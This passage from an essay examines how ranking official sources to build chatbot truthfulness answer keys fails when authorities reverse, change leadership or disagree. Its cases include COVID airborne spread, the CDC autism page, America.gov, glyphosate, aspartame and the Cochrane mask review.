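There was already some evidence for airborne spread. The Washington Examiner's *World Health Organization insists coronavirus not an airborne disease* reported that a US laboratory study released that month had found spread by aerosols, particles small enough to float, to be plausible. On 9 March the Japanese prime minister's office had told people to avoid places that combined poor ventilation, crowding and close conversation, though it admitted that it lacked firm evidence that this would help.

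More evidence of airborne spread followed, and *How covid-19 spreads*, by Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Tomlinson, lists ten lines of it. People caught the virus from others with whom they had shared only air. Infection was many times more common indoors than outdoors, and ventilation reduced it. Hospital staff became infected despite precautions against droplets, and animals infected each other through the air ducts connecting their cages. There was little direct evidence for spread by droplets or surfaces. The evidence is mostly observational or from laboratories, and none of the ten lines depends on a randomised trial.

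WHO changed its position on airborne spread of COVID-19 in stages. In July 2020, after an open letter from aerosol scientists, it published a new brief acknowledging possible airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. WHYY's *WHO* reported that it still considered aerosols unlikely to be a significant source of infection. In December 2021 it recommended that staff wear high-grade masks whenever they cared for COVID-19 patients, although its own infection-control guideline group dissented. By 2023 its public guidance, *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19): How is it transmitted?*, included "long-range airborne transmission" in poorly ventilated or crowded indoor spaces. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *We coped, but only just* (2026), concluded that Britain's initial infection-control guidance was flawed because it failed to consider how much the virus also spread by aerosols.

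Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "airborne". The hospital brief applied the term to particles under five thousandths of a millimetre that travel more than a metre. WHO's later *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* acknowledges that other disciplines used the term differently and that this may have added to the confusion. A chatbot that called the virus airborne in April 2020 could have been right by a physicist's definition but wrong by WHO's. But WHO's press statement also implied that people were safe from inhaling the virus at more than a metre, which was wrong whichever definition is used.

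Greenhalgh and her co-authors partly blame the evidence hierarchy, arguing that those who favoured the droplet theory emphasised randomised trials and gave too little weight to research on how particles move through air. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* makes a similar point about WHO's advisers, most of whom were hospital clinicians trained in evidence-based medicine. Greenhalgh had argued for airborne spread during the pandemic, so she isn't a neutral judge of who was at fault. Still, the criticism is plausible, because people can easily treat a claim as false when no trial supports it.

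The hierarchy itself doesn't justify that step, and no trial had shown that the virus wasn't airborne. The Oxford list, for example, puts both laboratory research and unappraised expert opinion on its bottom level, so it would have given an evaluator no reason to prefer either WHO's committee or the aerosol scientists over the other. The case is mainly evidence against ranking institutions.

Official statements may also serve purposes other than accuracy. Greenhalgh and colleagues think WHO may have withdrawn its description of the virus as "airborne" in February partly to avoid panic and a run on scarce protective equipment. Britain's public health agencies had at first classified the virus as an airborne hazard, which entitled staff to high-grade masks. By mid-March the health department feared a shortage of them and wanted guidance that allowed surgical masks in most circumstances. An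 agency might have good reasons to ration masks, but an evaluator who copies the resulting advice into an answer key is treating a supply decision as evidence of how the virus spreads.

### A reversal that was itself revised

The women in the Women's Health Initiative were 63 on average, according to the law firm Manatt's note *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025). Many women who want treatment for hot flushes are a decade or more younger, and a drug that is risky at 70 may be much less risky at 50. Yet prescriptions fell in every age group after 2002.

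On 10 November 2025, after a literature review and an expert panel meeting, the FDA announced that it would remove most of the boxed warnings on menopausal hormone products. Femtech Insider's *FDA Removes Black Box Warnings from Menopausal HRT Products* (2025) reports that the FDA would remove the warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia, but keep the warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. New labels for hormone products that act on the whole body would recommend starting within ten years of menopause or before the age of 60. The FDA has since approved new labels for a first group of six products.

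The FDA rejected applying the 2002 results to all women. Its decision doesn't show that the results were wrong, because the women in those trials did have more strokes and blood clots on hormones. Manson, who led the 2013 overview, told OPB that without the warning people might pay more attention to how the findings differ by age and health. The claim "hormone therapy raises the risk of heart disease" is too vague to score as true or false unless the question gives the woman's age, the type of hormone and how long ago she reached menopause.

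Some doctors worried that the FDA had used a flawed process, Perrone (2025) reports in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*. US health officials have gone well beyond calling the old warning too broad, claiming that women who start hormone therapy early have lower overall mortality, fewer fractures, and less heart disease and Alzheimer's disease (Pharmacy Times, *FDA removes black boxed warning from hormone therapies for menopause*, 2025). A 2015 systematic review cited by Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no effect on overall mortality, although an average could hide a benefit for younger women. The American Society of Clinical Oncology responded that women who have had breast cancer should still avoid hormones that act on the whole body (Consultant360, 2025).

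Calling a change of position a "reversal" assumes that the later position is correct. That assumption is safe for the heart drugs and for peanuts in high-risk infants. For hormones, it is reasonable to accept that the risks depend on age without accepting everything officials now claim about the benefits.

### How often tests overturn medical practice

Individual cases can't show how common reversals are, but two surveys of medical journals give some idea. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, went through ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, from 2001 to 2010. They found 1,344 articles about a medical practice, of which 363 tested a practice that was already established. The 363 tests came out as follows:

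| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed: no better than a lesser treatment | 146 | 40.2% |
| Reaffirmed: better than a lesser treatment | 138 | 38.0% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 21.8% |

Herrera-Perez and colleagues later reviewed only randomised trials, in three journals and mostly from 2003 to 2017. Of 3,017 trials of a medical practice, 1,373 tested something new and 1,644 tested established practice. They identified 415 possible reversals and dropped 19 because a systematic review contradicted them. The remaining 396 are 13% of all the trials and 24% of those that tested established practice. They grouped positive results with inconclusive ones, so their figures don't show what share of established practices were reaffirmed. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar count for cancer journals, found that 64 of 495 trials of established practice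 (13%) were reversals.

The 40% is a share of *tested* practices, not the chance that an official medical claim is false. Researchers are more likely to test a practice if they doubt it, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. In an invented example, doctors use 1,000 practices and doubt 100 of them. Researchers test those 100 and find that 40 don't work. If 2% of the 900 untested practices also don't work, that adds 18, and the overall failure rate is 5.8%. If the untested practices fail as often as the tested ones, the overall rate is 40%. We can't tell from the surveys which rate is closer to the truth.

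An established practice isn't necessarily an official position, either. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or if doctors or patients used it outside research. One of their reversals is the use of fitness trackers for long-term weight loss, a practice that a truthfulness evaluation would be unlikely to take from a health agency. In another, researchers found that vitamin A supplements didn't reduce deaths among newborns in Ghana. An international vitamin A group had supported supplements for young infants, but WHO had said the evidence was insufficient to recommend them, so an evaluator who deferred to WHO would have avoided the mistake. Official advice did fail for women whose waters break a few weeks early. The American and British colleges of obstetricians both supported immediate delivery, but a trial found that waiting didn't increase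 infections and led to fewer breathing problems in the babies.

"Reversed" also covers different degrees of failure. The heart drugs killed people, while many other practices were just no better than a cheaper or older option. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. Reviews were inconclusive for another 109, and the remaining 78 had no review, so later evidence may support some of these practices.

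Neither count can show whether a ranking of studies is correct. Herrera-Perez and colleagues required a randomised trial to show a reversal, and they accepted a review as confirmation only if its conclusions rested on trials. Under that definition, trials can overturn observational studies but not the reverse. The counts are better evidence about standard practice, which did badly when researchers tested it.

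### Scoring with a frozen answer key

Two of these cases show what a reversal does to a truthfulness score. Suppose an evaluator builds an answer key with a fixed tie-break and doesn't update it. For allergy the top source is the AAP, and for COVID-19 it is WHO. A chatbot then makes claims that later became the accepted view:

| Claim | Date of the key | Top source's position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
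| Eating peanut in infancy lowers a high-risk child's chance of peanut allergy | 2007 | Delay peanuts until age three | False |
| The same claim | 2014 | Too little data on any dietary measure | Unsupported |
| COVID-19 can spread through the air in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms | April 2020 | COVID-19 is not airborne | False |
| The same claim | December 2020 | Possible in such rooms, but unlikely to be a significant source | Probably true |
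| Staff need high-grade masks for all care of COVID-19 patients | December 2020 | Needed only for certain procedures | False |

The evaluator has to interpret the source in most of these rows. The AAP's advice in 2000 was an instruction to parents, so the evaluator has to turn it into a factual claim that eating peanut early doesn't protect children from allergy. In 2014, the evaluator has to decide whether "too little data" counts as a verdict. If it doesn't, the evaluator moves down to the next source, which might be *Primary prevention of allergic disease through nutritional interventions*, a set of recommendations from a US allergy academy that accepts solid foods from four to six months. Permission to introduce a food isn't a claim that it prevents allergy, so the score would probably stay at "unsupported".

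The 2014 score is defensible even though the claim was true. LEAP hadn't reported yet, so a chatbot that stated the protective effect as a fact would have claimed more than anyone knew. The best earlier clue was that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among children of similar ancestry in Israel, where babies usually start eating peanut snacks at about seven months. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and Du Toit and colleagues treated the tenfold gap as a reason to run a trial.

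The 2007 score is a worse mistake, because the AAP had given no evidence for its advice and the chatbot's claim was at least as well supported as the opposite. Du Toit and colleagues had begun enrolling infants in the LEAP trial in December 2006. An answer key based on the evidence would have marked both "early peanut protects" and "early peanut does harm" as unsupported. The fixed tie-break marks the first as false and would probably mark the second as true.

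In April 2020 the right answer was probably also that airborne spread was plausible but unproven. By December the evidence was much stronger and WHO had partly accepted it, so the chatbot's score would have depended heavily on how the evaluator worded the question. The chatbot would probably have passed on the general claim about crowded rooms, but it would have failed for another year on the claim about masks, which followed from much the same evidence.

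### What follows from these reversals

These cases show that highly ranked sources can be wrong about important questions, sometimes while sounding certain, and that official correction can be slow. Some of the delay was unavoidable. LEAP had to follow children until they were five, so no method of weighing sources could have produced its result sooner. The avoidable delay is the time between good evidence appearing and the source changing its position. After LEAP, the first guidance took six months. WHO took about 21 months to go from its tweet to recommending high-grade masks for all care of COVID-19 patients, though strong evidence existed for much of that time. If the FDA is right about hormones, its warning stood for 22 years, but people still disagree about when the evidence became good enough to change it.

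Reversals don't prove that another method would have done better, because it would have had only the evidence available at the time. In April 2020, an evaluator who counted official sources would have found the British government saying much the same thing as WHO and taken that as confirmation. An evaluator who weighed the evidence might have consulted an aerosol scientist, or might have asked a hospital infection specialist and got WHO's answer again.

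Reversals are also a biased sample, since people remember the challengers who turned out to be right. In the survey by Prasad and colleagues, tests reversed 146 established practices and reaffirmed 138, leaving out the inconclusive ones. Always siding against established practice would therefore have been right only 51% of the time, even among practices that somebody thought worth testing.

A better method would have to identify the weak positions in advance. One hint from these cases is that the overturned position often had little direct evidence at the time. Nobody had shown that the heart drugs saved lives, the AAP presented no evidence for delaying peanuts, and the evidence for droplets was thin. An evaluator who checked for this would have marked more claims as unsupported and fewer as false. But this rule would also mark as unsupported plenty of advice that turns out to be correct.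 To find out whether this rule is better overall, someone would have to apply both methods to the same claims, including those on which the official answer held up, using only what was known on a given date.

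## What happens when the top source changes its position?

Most of the reversals in the last section followed from new scientific evidence, though sometimes slowly. An agency can also change its position because it has new leadership. If a source hierarchy lists the agency by name, the new position gets the same rank as the old one, whatever the reason for the change.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

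Many evaluators would have put the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, near the top of a medical ranking. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* reports that the CDC replaced its page on vaccines and autism on 19 November 2025. The agency had previously said that studies showed no connection between the two, according to an Axios report quoted in Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025). A saved copy of the earlier page lists a 2014 meta-analysis of case-control and cohort studies among its sources.

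On its new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" because, according to the agency, researchers have "not ruled out" a causal role for the vaccines given to infants. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", is still there, but with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the agency kept it under an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, had announced at the confirmation hearing of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the health secretary, that the CDC would not remove such statements, according to the advocacy group Protect Our Care. An automated grader that read only the heading would score the old claim as true, while one that read the text underneath would score it as unsupported.

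The stated reason for the change is the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. A spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, described the new page as "gold standard, evidence-based science". But Kennedy, a longtime opponent of vaccines, told the New York Times that he had personally ordered the change, and nobody consulted the CDC's developmental disability group, according to an article reposted by the health magazine POZ.

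### What the studies show

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) traces the idea that vaccines cause autism to a study that its journal later withdrew. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said that more than 40 high-quality studies, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, clearly show no link.

Two of the largest studies of autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine come from Denmark. One, published in 2002, followed more than 500,000 children, 82% of whom had received the vaccine, and found no association, according to IFLScience. The other covered more than 650,000 children born between 1999 and 2010 and also found no association, according to the advocacy group Voices for Vaccines.

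No study of this kind can show that a risk is exactly zero. Suppose 2% of children have autism, and researchers compare 410,000 vaccinated children with 90,000 unvaccinated ones. Chance alone would typically make the two rates differ by about 500 cases per million, so the study could not detect a vaccine effect of one extra case per million. It would almost certainly detect a rise from 2% to 2.2%, which is 2,000 extra cases per million. Nearly any proposed cause of autism is therefore "not ruled out", including turtles, an example Techdirt gives.

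The CDC's new page makes one reasonable point. Official reviews of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTaP) found too little evidence to accept or reject a link with autism. The Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, reached that conclusion in 2012, and the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) repeated it in 2014 and 2021. The same bodies rated the evidence against a link with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine as strong, so a single statement about all vaccines hides a difference in the evidence.

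The rest of the CDC's argument is weaker. It discounts the MMR studies partly because they are observational, a familiar argument from evidence hierarchies, but then presents the parallel rise of autism and vaccination since the 1980s as grounds for concern, which is much poorer observational evidence. It also cites a Danish study of aluminium in vaccines that reported no increase in neurodevelopmental disorders, but picks out one subgroup from the supplementary tables with a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome. When enough subgroups are examined, a few will show higher rates by chance.

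The complaint about ignored studies also conflicts with the agency's own account, which describes two studies that reviewers examined and found weak. The Institute of Medicine discounted one, which found an association with DTaP, because the data came from voluntary reports and included no unvaccinated children for comparison. AHRQ reviewed the other, on hepatitis B vaccine, and judged it insufficient.

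### How doctors responded

Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, interviewed John Snyder, a Massachusetts paediatrician who had relied on the CDC for 30 years. He now calls it "a completely unreputable source of information". His trust began to fall before the autism page changed, partly because Kennedy had dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory board and appointed replacements, some of them prominent vaccine sceptics. By August 2026 many paediatricians felt they could no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and some were writing their own material.

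The department's promised research didn't settle the matter. PhillyVoice's *Kennedy's quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls as Trump orders baseless changes* (2026) reported in August that the department had missed its deadline for definitive answers about the causes of autism. The new wording was still on the CDC's website in September.

These doctors noticed that a source had become less reliable and gave it less weight, which the fixed tie-break forbids. As the earlier arithmetic showed, doing this can prevent a large loss of accuracy. An evaluator who had committed to following the CDC would have had to keep following it or break the rule. The change was also easy to notice, because the page was famous and the revision made national news. A quiet edit to a page about an obscure drug might go unnoticed for years.

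### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, promising a chatbot that gives "simple answers only from official government sources". The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. This resembles a source hierarchy with official sources at the top and nothing below them, so one might expect the chatbot to repeat whatever the administration wants people to hear.

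On the first day it often did the opposite. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) and Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, give examples:

| President Trump's claim | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| Widespread fraud cost him the 2020 election | Official federal sources don't show this |
| Grocery prices have come "way down" since President Biden left office | Official figures show no sharp fall since January 2025 |
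| Tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden | There were 139 farm bankruptcies under Chapter 12 in 2023 |
| The United States was requiring "72 jabs" for children | It required no such number, and the CDC only gives guidance to clinicians |
| Climate change is a "hoax" | Recent warming comes largely from human emissions |

The farm figure covers only one year and one kind of bankruptcy, but it is still very far from tens of thousands.

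The chatbot then began to decline some of these questions. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, it stopped answering a question about the 2020 election on the grounds that the question was political. Legum found that it refused a question about grocery prices on Tuesday afternoon but was answering such questions again by evening. On Wednesday it declined a question about election fraud that it had answered the day before, though it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

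Answers also varied between users. In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) reports that at about 9:15 on Wednesday morning she asked the bot who won the 2020 election and got a refusal, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. By the time she published the article that afternoon, she was also getting Biden as the answer.

Nobody outside the project has confirmed why this happened. The headline of Weissert (2026), *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, attributes this to the White House, but the article contains no evidence that the White House ordered it. A former federal technology official told Lotz that the models might treat these questions as borderline and refuse at random, that Gemini and Grok might handle them differently, or that some users might be seeing stored answers up to two hours old. Rumman Chowdhury,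 who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that it could be chance but said the chatbot's restrictions might also be steering it towards what the president wants. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

Whatever the cause, two evaluators who used the chatbot to build an answer key on Wednesday morning could have produced different keys. This undermines a practical argument for a fixed order, which is that anyone can reproduce the results. Evaluators could avoid the problem by consulting the underlying documents directly.

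Health questions are a harder test, because the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other topics, and it got some right and some wrong. On launch day, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". But a chatbot that can only use his department's pages can't offer much of a second opinion on subjects where those pages are wrong.

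### Official records and official summaries

America.gov showed that official sources can be a check on officials. The president runs the executive branch, yet its price statistics and climate pages publicly contradicted his claims. An evaluator who dismissed all government sources as political would have discarded some of the best evidence against those claims.

The CDC page shows the opposite danger, that whoever controls the top source controls the verdict. How easily one person can change a source seems to depend partly on the kind of document. Statisticians calculate a price index from many routine measurements, and a bankruptcy count comes from individual filings, so falsifying either would probably require many people to cooperate. A web page that sums up the research on autism is an interpretation, and one senior official could have it rewritten. But the climate pages were also summaries,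 and they still contradicted the president, so a summary isn't unreliable merely because someone could change it.

One agency can also produce both kinds of evidence. The chatbot used CDC material to correct the claim about 72 injections ten months after the agency had rewritten its autism page. A ranking that puts "the CDC" on a single level gives both kinds equal weight.

Officials can influence the top source by rewriting it or by stopping it from publishing a position. A fixed tie-break works better in the second case, because the evaluator then moves down to the next source, which may be a good one.

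### Fixing the top rank by name, date or procedure

An evaluator who still wants a fixed ranking has to decide what exactly holds the top rank. There are at least three options:

- **By name:** the CDC ranks first, and its current position counts.
- **By date:** the CDC's website ranks first as it stood on a chosen day, such as 30 December 2024.
- **By procedure:** first place goes to whichever body has followed stated methods, such as a documented search for studies, explicit rules for including them, and consultation with specialists.

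Suppose an evaluator scores three claims in December 2025. For the ranking by procedure, assume that the reviews by AHRQ and the Institute of Medicine qualify and the new CDC page doesn't.

| Claim | By name | By date | By procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines do not cause autism | Unsupported, or true if the grader reads only the heading | True | Unsupported, unless the grader splits it by vaccine |
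| The MMR vaccine does not cause autism | Probably unsupported | True | True |
| The DTaP vaccine causes autism | Unsupported | False | Unsupported |

A fixed ranking of named sources gives the worst result on MMR, where the evidence is strongest. The reference answer changed within a day, though the department justified the change by citing a law on information quality rather than a new discovery. The facts had not changed, so the answer key was tracking the agency's leadership. The result also depends heavily on which source is ranked first. An evaluator who had chosen PAHO would have scored "vaccines do not cause autism" as true throughout.

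Listing an agency by name works well for claims about its own decisions, such as which vaccines the CDC currently recommends. A saved copy of the CDC's recommendations would give the wrong answer once they changed.

Fixing the rank by date protects the answer key from later interference, and people already use old versions this way. When Pharmacy Times covered the CDC's change in November 2025, it cited an archived copy of the page from December 2024. History of Vaccines' reference page *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* (2025) instead responded to the change by updating its own text within days.

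But a frozen copy preserves mistakes as well as good answers, as the 2007 answer key on peanuts did. The December 2024 copy likewise would not reflect a later study that found a real harm from some vaccine. A strict grader using it might also mark down a chatbot for explaining that the evidence is strong for MMR but thinner for DTaP, even though that answer is better than the key's.

If the evaluation uses a saved copy of the source, somebody also has to pick the copy's date. An evaluator who chooses December 2024 after reading the new page has already decided, on other evidence, that the old page was right. Choosing the date before any dispute avoids this, but then it is partly luck whether the source was reliable on that date.

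Ranking sources by the procedure that produced them better explains why the new page should lose its place. The secretary ordered the change and nobody consulted the agency's specialists, so the page would fail a rule requiring consultation even if its conclusion were correct. Ranking by procedure also lets the answer change when a later review finds something new.

Its weakness here is that it scores both "DTaP causes autism" and "DTaP does not cause autism" as unsupported, although the second is far more likely. Voices for Vaccines points to research suggesting that autism is mostly genetic and begins before birth. This is evidence against any infant vaccine causing autism, including vaccines with few studies of their own. A review limited to studies of one vaccine and one outcome can miss this kind of evidence.

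An institution can also imitate good procedure. The new CDC page has numbered references, quotes official reviews and cites a law on data quality. A grader with a checklist might pass it unless the checklist covered who wrote the page and whether specialists had reviewed it. Outsiders often can't find that out, and in this case they know partly because Kennedy told a newspaper.

Someone therefore has to judge whether a source followed its methods, and that judge can be compromised too. Four days after the page changed, Larson (2025), who has a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, asked the department to correct the errors and remove the page, but the department's own secretary had ordered the change. An evaluator could appoint an outside body to make such judgments, but would then have to choose that body by name.

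## How does a fixed tie-break behave on contested claims?

The CDC's new page made a well-supported claim about the MMR vaccine look doubtful. Other claims are contested, meaning that competent sources disagree about them at the time of scoring. This can happen in at least five ways:

- The evidence is unsettled, and informed people interpret it differently.
- Two authorities of equal rank reach opposite conclusions.
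- Two authorities answer different questions and only appear to disagree.
- People agree on the facts but have different values, such as how much risk they will accept.
- The top source hedges or has published no position.

Many real disputes combine these. The fixed tie-break handles them all the same way, but it fails differently in each case.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. But in November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it is unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard, according to *Glyphosate*, the press release on EFSA's review.

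Suppose an evaluator scored the claim "glyphosate probably causes cancer in humans" at the end of 2015. The verdict depends on the ranking:

| Ranking | Verdict |
|---|---|
| IARC above EFSA | True |
| EFSA above IARC | False |
| WHO above EFSA | True, because IARC belongs to WHO |
| All official agencies on one level | None, because the rule needs a strict order |

Both agencies are expert public bodies, so ranking one above the other would mostly amount to choosing the answer. Their general records don't help much in deciding which to rank first. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) compared IARC's classifications with the European Union's for 53 pesticides both had assessed. The classifications were equivalent for 29. Where they differed, the EU was stricter slightly more often than IARC.

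A common explanation is that IARC and EFSA answered different questions. A hazard is something that can cause harm at some dose, while a risk is the chance of harm at the doses people actually get. A commentator quoted by Lincoln Daily News in November 2015 said that IARC had identified a hazard and EFSA had assessed a risk.

That is only part of the explanation, because EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard. The main reason EFSA (2015) gave was that IARC had considered both glyphosate and the weedkillers that contain it, while the EU had considered only glyphosate itself. Some of those products contain other ingredients that may damage DNA. A committee of the European Chemicals Agency later assessed the hazard alone and also found no grounds for classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, as ECHA (2022) explained in reply to a critical report.

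The agencies also disagreed about what the evidence showed. Portier, Armstrong and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*, a defence of IARC with 94 authors, accused EFSA of dismissing real signs of cancer. Several case-control studies in people had linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. The only cohort study had not, and the EU's experts gave it more weight. The Oxford levels would support that choice, since they rank cohort studies above case-control studies. But Portier and colleagues pointed out that the cohort study had only 92 cases of the cancer, compared with 650 in one pooled case-control analysis, and had followed people for a median of 6.7 years, which is probably too short for many cancers to appear. It estimated a relative risk of 1.1, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.9, so it couldn't rule out a large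 increase.

The animal evidence was just as open to interpretation. In one study, kidney tumours appeared in 1 of 49 male mice that got no glyphosate, 0 of 49 on a low dose, 1 of 50 on a middle dose and 3 of 50 on the highest dose. IARC's experts counted this as a significant upward trend. The EU's experts objected that no dose group differed significantly from the untreated mice. The highest dose was nearly five times the recommended maximum for such studies, and Tarazona and colleagues think it made the mice ill enough to explain the tumours. Portier and colleagues replied that trend tests are better at detecting rare tumours, and that the EU's report showed no serious poisoning at that dose.

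So this dispute combines unsettled evidence, authorities of equal rank and partly different questions, but a fixed tie-break reduces it to "true" or "false".

The difference in scope can also lead a grader to opposite verdicts on glyphosate and the weedkillers that contain it. Suppose EFSA ranks first, and a chatbot states that weedkillers containing glyphosate probably cause cancer. EFSA left the assessment of those products to national authorities, so a strict grader would find no EFSA position and move down to IARC, which assessed both glyphosate and the products. The grader would mark this claim true but the same claim about glyphosate false. Both verdicts could be correct if another ingredient causes the cancer, but the grader would have reached them without examining any other ingredient.

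The agencies still disagree. The EU chemicals agency's committee kept its position in September 2026, after reviewing a study that found leukaemia and other cancers in rats at doses the EU considers safe (Henderson, 2026, *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*). In the United States, the disagreement is now within the government. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, reports that researchers at the National Institutes of Health released three analyses in November linking glyphosate to cancer, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) maintains that there is no link. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026), a post on the epidemiologist's blog Health Nerd, argues that the three documents contain no new data and don't support much of a link. The EPA expects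 to finish an updated risk assessment early in 2027 (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*). Until then, an evaluator who ranks "the US government" first has no single answer to defer to.

### Aspartame

On 14 July 2023, two expert bodies published conclusions about aspartame, a sweetener used in diet drinks. IARC classified it as possibly carcinogenic to humans. JECFA, a committee on food additives run jointly by WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, kept its existing limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and said that consumption within this limit is safe. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, the limit is 2,800 milligrams a day, or about 9 to 14 cans of diet drink at 200 to 300 milligrams a can.

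These conclusions are compatible. IARC and JECFA's joint press release, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), explains that IARC's categories describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how likely anyone is to get cancer from a given amount. "Possibly carcinogenic" is the third highest of four levels. IARC uses it, for example, when the evidence in humans is limited and not convincing. JECFA also found the human evidence unconvincing, so the two bodies agreed about the studies more than their labels suggest.

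The headlines made the WHO's findings on aspartame sound contradictory. New Food's *Aspartame “possibly carcinogenic to humans”, confirms WHO* (2023) appeared on the same day as Food Manufacture's *WHO says no change to aspartame guidance following cancer concerns* (2023).

Suppose WHO is the top source and a chatbot makes three claims:

| Claim | Verdict from IARC | Verdict from JECFA |
|---|---|---|
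| There is limited evidence that aspartame can cause cancer | True | Probably true |
| Two cans of diet drink a day are within the safe limit for a 70 kg adult | Not covered | True |
| Aspartame is dangerous | True, if the grader equates hazard with danger | False |

The tie-break causes no trouble for the precise claims. For the vague claim, the same top source gave opposite verdicts on the same day, and ranking IARC and JECFA separately would only hide the problem. If IARC came first, a careless grader could even mark JECFA's safe limit as false because IARC had called aspartame possibly carcinogenic. The evaluator needs to work out what each claim means before looking for an authority on it. Often only one of the two bodies will have answered the question.

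### The Cochrane review of masks

Cochrane is a nonprofit that produces systematic reviews of health care. *Masking for COVID-19 and other respiratory viral infections* describes its reviews as often considered the gold standard for resolving medical controversies, so a typical medical ranking would put them first. In January 2023, Cochrane published an updated review of masks and other physical measures, *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*.

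The review included 12 trials comparing medical masks with no masks, ten in the community and two among health workers. In nine trials with 276,917 participants, the relative risk of an illness resembling flu or COVID-19 was 0.95, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.09. That interval is compatible with anything from 16% fewer illnesses to 9% more. For laboratory-confirmed infections, the relative risk was 1.01 and the interval was wider, from 0.72 to 1.42.

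These trials mostly tested the effect of giving people masks and encouraging their use, and many people didn't wear them. In the most heavily weighted trial, 42.3% of the encouraged group wore masks, compared with 13.3% of the other group. If wearing a mask cut the wearer's own risk by 20% and had no effect on anyone else, the trial would show a relative risk of about (1 − 0.2 × 0.423) / (1 − 0.2 × 0.133) = 0.94. A useful 20% reduction for each wearer would therefore appear as a 6% reduction across the group, which is well inside the review's interval.

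FactCheck.org's *What the Cochrane Review Says About Masks For COVID-19* (2023) describes the only two of the 12 trials that took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Bangladesh, giving out free masks and promoting their use reduced COVID-like illness by about 10%. In Denmark, people who received masks and advice to wear them had 18% fewer infections, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several experts told FactCheck.org that this evidence leans towards a small benefit.

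The review reports in its results that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference", but concludes that the effects of masks are uncertain. Many people repeated only the first, less cautious statement, and Scientific American lists headlines such as "Masks Still Don't Work". The lead author, Tom Jefferson, said in an interview that there was no evidence that masks make any difference.

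In Cochrane's *Statement on Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory* (2023), its editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called "masks don't work" an inaccurate and misleading interpretation of the review. She said the review had examined whether promoting mask-wearing slows the spread of viruses, that the results were inconclusive, and that the review could not address whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk. She also apologised for unclear wording in the summary for general readers.

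An evaluator who ranks Cochrane first therefore still has to choose which passage to use:

| Passage the grader uses | "Wearing masks makes little or no difference" | "Wearing a mask lowers a person's risk of infection" |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' results | True | False |
| The authors' conclusions | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The editor-in-chief's statement | Not covered, so the next source decides | Not covered, so the next source decides |

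If the next source is another review, the verdicts could reverse. Kvalsvig, Baker and Greenhalgh (2024) report in *The science is certain* that a later evidence review found masks valuable for preventing the spread of infections. The claim that masks make little difference would then be judged false.

Much of the confusion comes from the difference between finding no effect and failing to determine whether there is one. *Conclusiveness of Cochrane Reviews on Nursing Interventions for Patients with Cancer* counts a review as conclusive if it finds two treatments equally effective, and as inconclusive if the evidence is too poor to decide. The width of the intervals fits Soares-Weiser's reading better, although "little or no difference" sounds conclusive.

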